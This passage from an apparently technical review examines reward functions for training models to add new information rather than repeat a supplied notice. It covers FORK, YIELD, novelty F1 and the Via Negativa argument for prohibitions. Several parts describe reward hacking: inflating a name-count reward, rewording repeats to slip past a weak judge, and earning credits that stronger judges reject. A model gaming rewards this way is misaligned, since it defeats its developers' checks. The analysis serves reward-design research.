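FORK was the only reward in this comparison that improved both. The standard rubric made answers nearly four times as long as the original model's, while FORK (with β = 1) made them about one and a half times as long. Raising the weight of the absence criteria left answers almost as long as under the standard rubric, with slightly lower precision.

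The gain on absence criteria is only 2.5 points over the untrained model. The weak spot is judging necessity, where the judge used in training had a correlation of just 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models. FORK also compares an answer's sentences with one another and with the rubric, so it would give full credit for repeating the notice if the rubric listed the notice's facts.

### Rewards for new information

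A few rewards do depend on what has come before. *YIELD* uses a literal set difference. If E_{t+1} is the set of names, events and similar items in the interviewee's reply, and E_{≤t} the set of those mentioned so far, the interviewer's reward is

$$R_{t+1} = |E_{t+1} \setminus E_{\le t}|$$

A model could inflate this reward by asking for a list of names. The researchers reduced the risk by computing rewards only on recorded conversations between people and by giving no credit for items that the interviewer had introduced. However, because the reward counts names, it gives no credit for "the closure begins in early May", which contains no new name.

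Other rewards penalise repetition more directly. *BALAR* (2026) describes a reward for a model that questions patients. It gives credit for reducing uncertainty about the clinical answer and deducts 0.1 for a repeated question. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalises a sentence of reasoning if it closely resembles earlier ones. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) comes closest to penalising repetition of a supplied text. It penalises a model for reusing word sequences from irrelevant parts of the prompt, but it also rewards reusing the relevant parts, which is the opposite of what the bridge request needs.

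None of them checks whether the facts in an answer are already in a supplied text, and no published reward appears to do so. The rest of this discussion is therefore based on reasoning rather than published results.

Novelty precision on its own would be a poor reward. An answer that gives only the repair cost gets full marks, and adding more facts can lower that score but not raise it. An empty answer has no repeats. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) found something similar when it trained a model to summarise its own reasoning. With a reward that only penalised length, the summaries shrank to a median of 139 tokens, and accuracy was 11.2 points lower than with the full reward.

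Adding novelty recall fixes this but requires a list of the new facts, which may be incomplete. Suppose the list for the bridge has the bus timetable and the repair cost but not the rule for cyclists. The table shows the F1 scores of three answers. In the third column, a fact counts against precision only if the notice covers it. In the fourth, it counts against precision if it isn't on the list.

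| Answer | Complete list | Incomplete list, precision from the notice | Incomplete list, precision from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| The three new facts | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Timetable and cost only | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

If precision is measured against the list, training would teach the model to drop the rule for cyclists. Measuring it against the notice avoids that penalty, although the model still gains nothing by including the rule. But using the notice can also reward invented or irrelevant additions, so the reward would need a separate check for truth and relevance. It would also need a special case for prompts where nothing new remains.

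Paraphrases are a harder problem. Suppose the judge catches 95% of word-for-word repeats but only 60% of reworded ones. It would miss reworded repeats eight times as often, so training would reward the model for disguising repeats. Reinforcement learning tends to find such gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, in training with a weak judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits on medical questions early on and 65% later. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

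An experiment could test all this with pairs of news articles in which the later one updates the earlier one. Researchers would train separate copies of one model, using novelty precision alone for one, precision and recall combined for another, and DPO on answers and their revisions for a third. Each copy would then answer new prompts with and without the exclusion constraint, including some where the later article adds nothing. People rather than the training judge would check the facts and count exact and reworded repeats separately.

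If the analysis is right, the first copy will write short answers with low recall. The second will repeat fewer sentences word for word, but the number of reworded repeats will fall much less unless the judge is good at recognising them.

### Whether prohibitions are easier to learn

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should rely more on negative feedback in general. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and how much detail they want, and these factors affect one another. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of that, so a model learns shortcuts such as agreeing with the user. But an error such as a false statement or a breach of format is either present or absent, Cheng argues, and a judge can check for it without knowing everything the user values. And each new prohibition can only narrow the range of permitted answers.

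The paper presents no experiments but cites several methods that work with negative examples alone. One penalises wrong solutions to mathematics problems without rewarding right ones, and matches standard reinforcement learning. Cheng also predicts that more capable models will give shorter answers with more information per token, because they know more about what to leave out. So far the support for this prediction is informal.

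Mahmoud and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a rubric can list what a good answer should include but can hardly list all the ways an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The two positions are partly about different things, because checking an answer for one known fault can be easy even if nobody could list every possible fault. A single prohibition, such as "Do not contradict established facts", can also cover an unlimited number of statements.

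A judge can often easily prove a violation of the rule against repeating a supplied text, such as a notice, which fits Cheng's argument, but needs the whole notice to confirm that a fact is new. The rule also lacks the stability that Cheng attributes to prohibitions, because whether "The bridge closes on 3 May" is a repeat depends on whether the reader has the notice.

Narrowing the permitted answers also doesn't guarantee a good one, because an empty answer doesn't break any prohibition. Cheng accepts that helpfulness may need positive feedback.

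Learning from negative feedback also differs from obeying a negative instruction. Feedback during training changes the model's weights, and the prompt needn't mention the fault. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that purely negative methods tell a model what to avoid without offering an alternative. They depend on the model's existing preferences for a better one. That can work in mathematics if the model already tends towards correct solutions. With the notice, as with blocked words, the most likely replacement is the same fact reworded.

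An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so what to avoid has to be specified in the prompt, and its presence there makes the model more likely to repeat it. Developers also can't train a model to avoid each excluded fact, because those facts change with every request. If they penalised a model for stating the facts in the bridge notice, it might also withhold the closing date from the next person who asks when the bridge closes.
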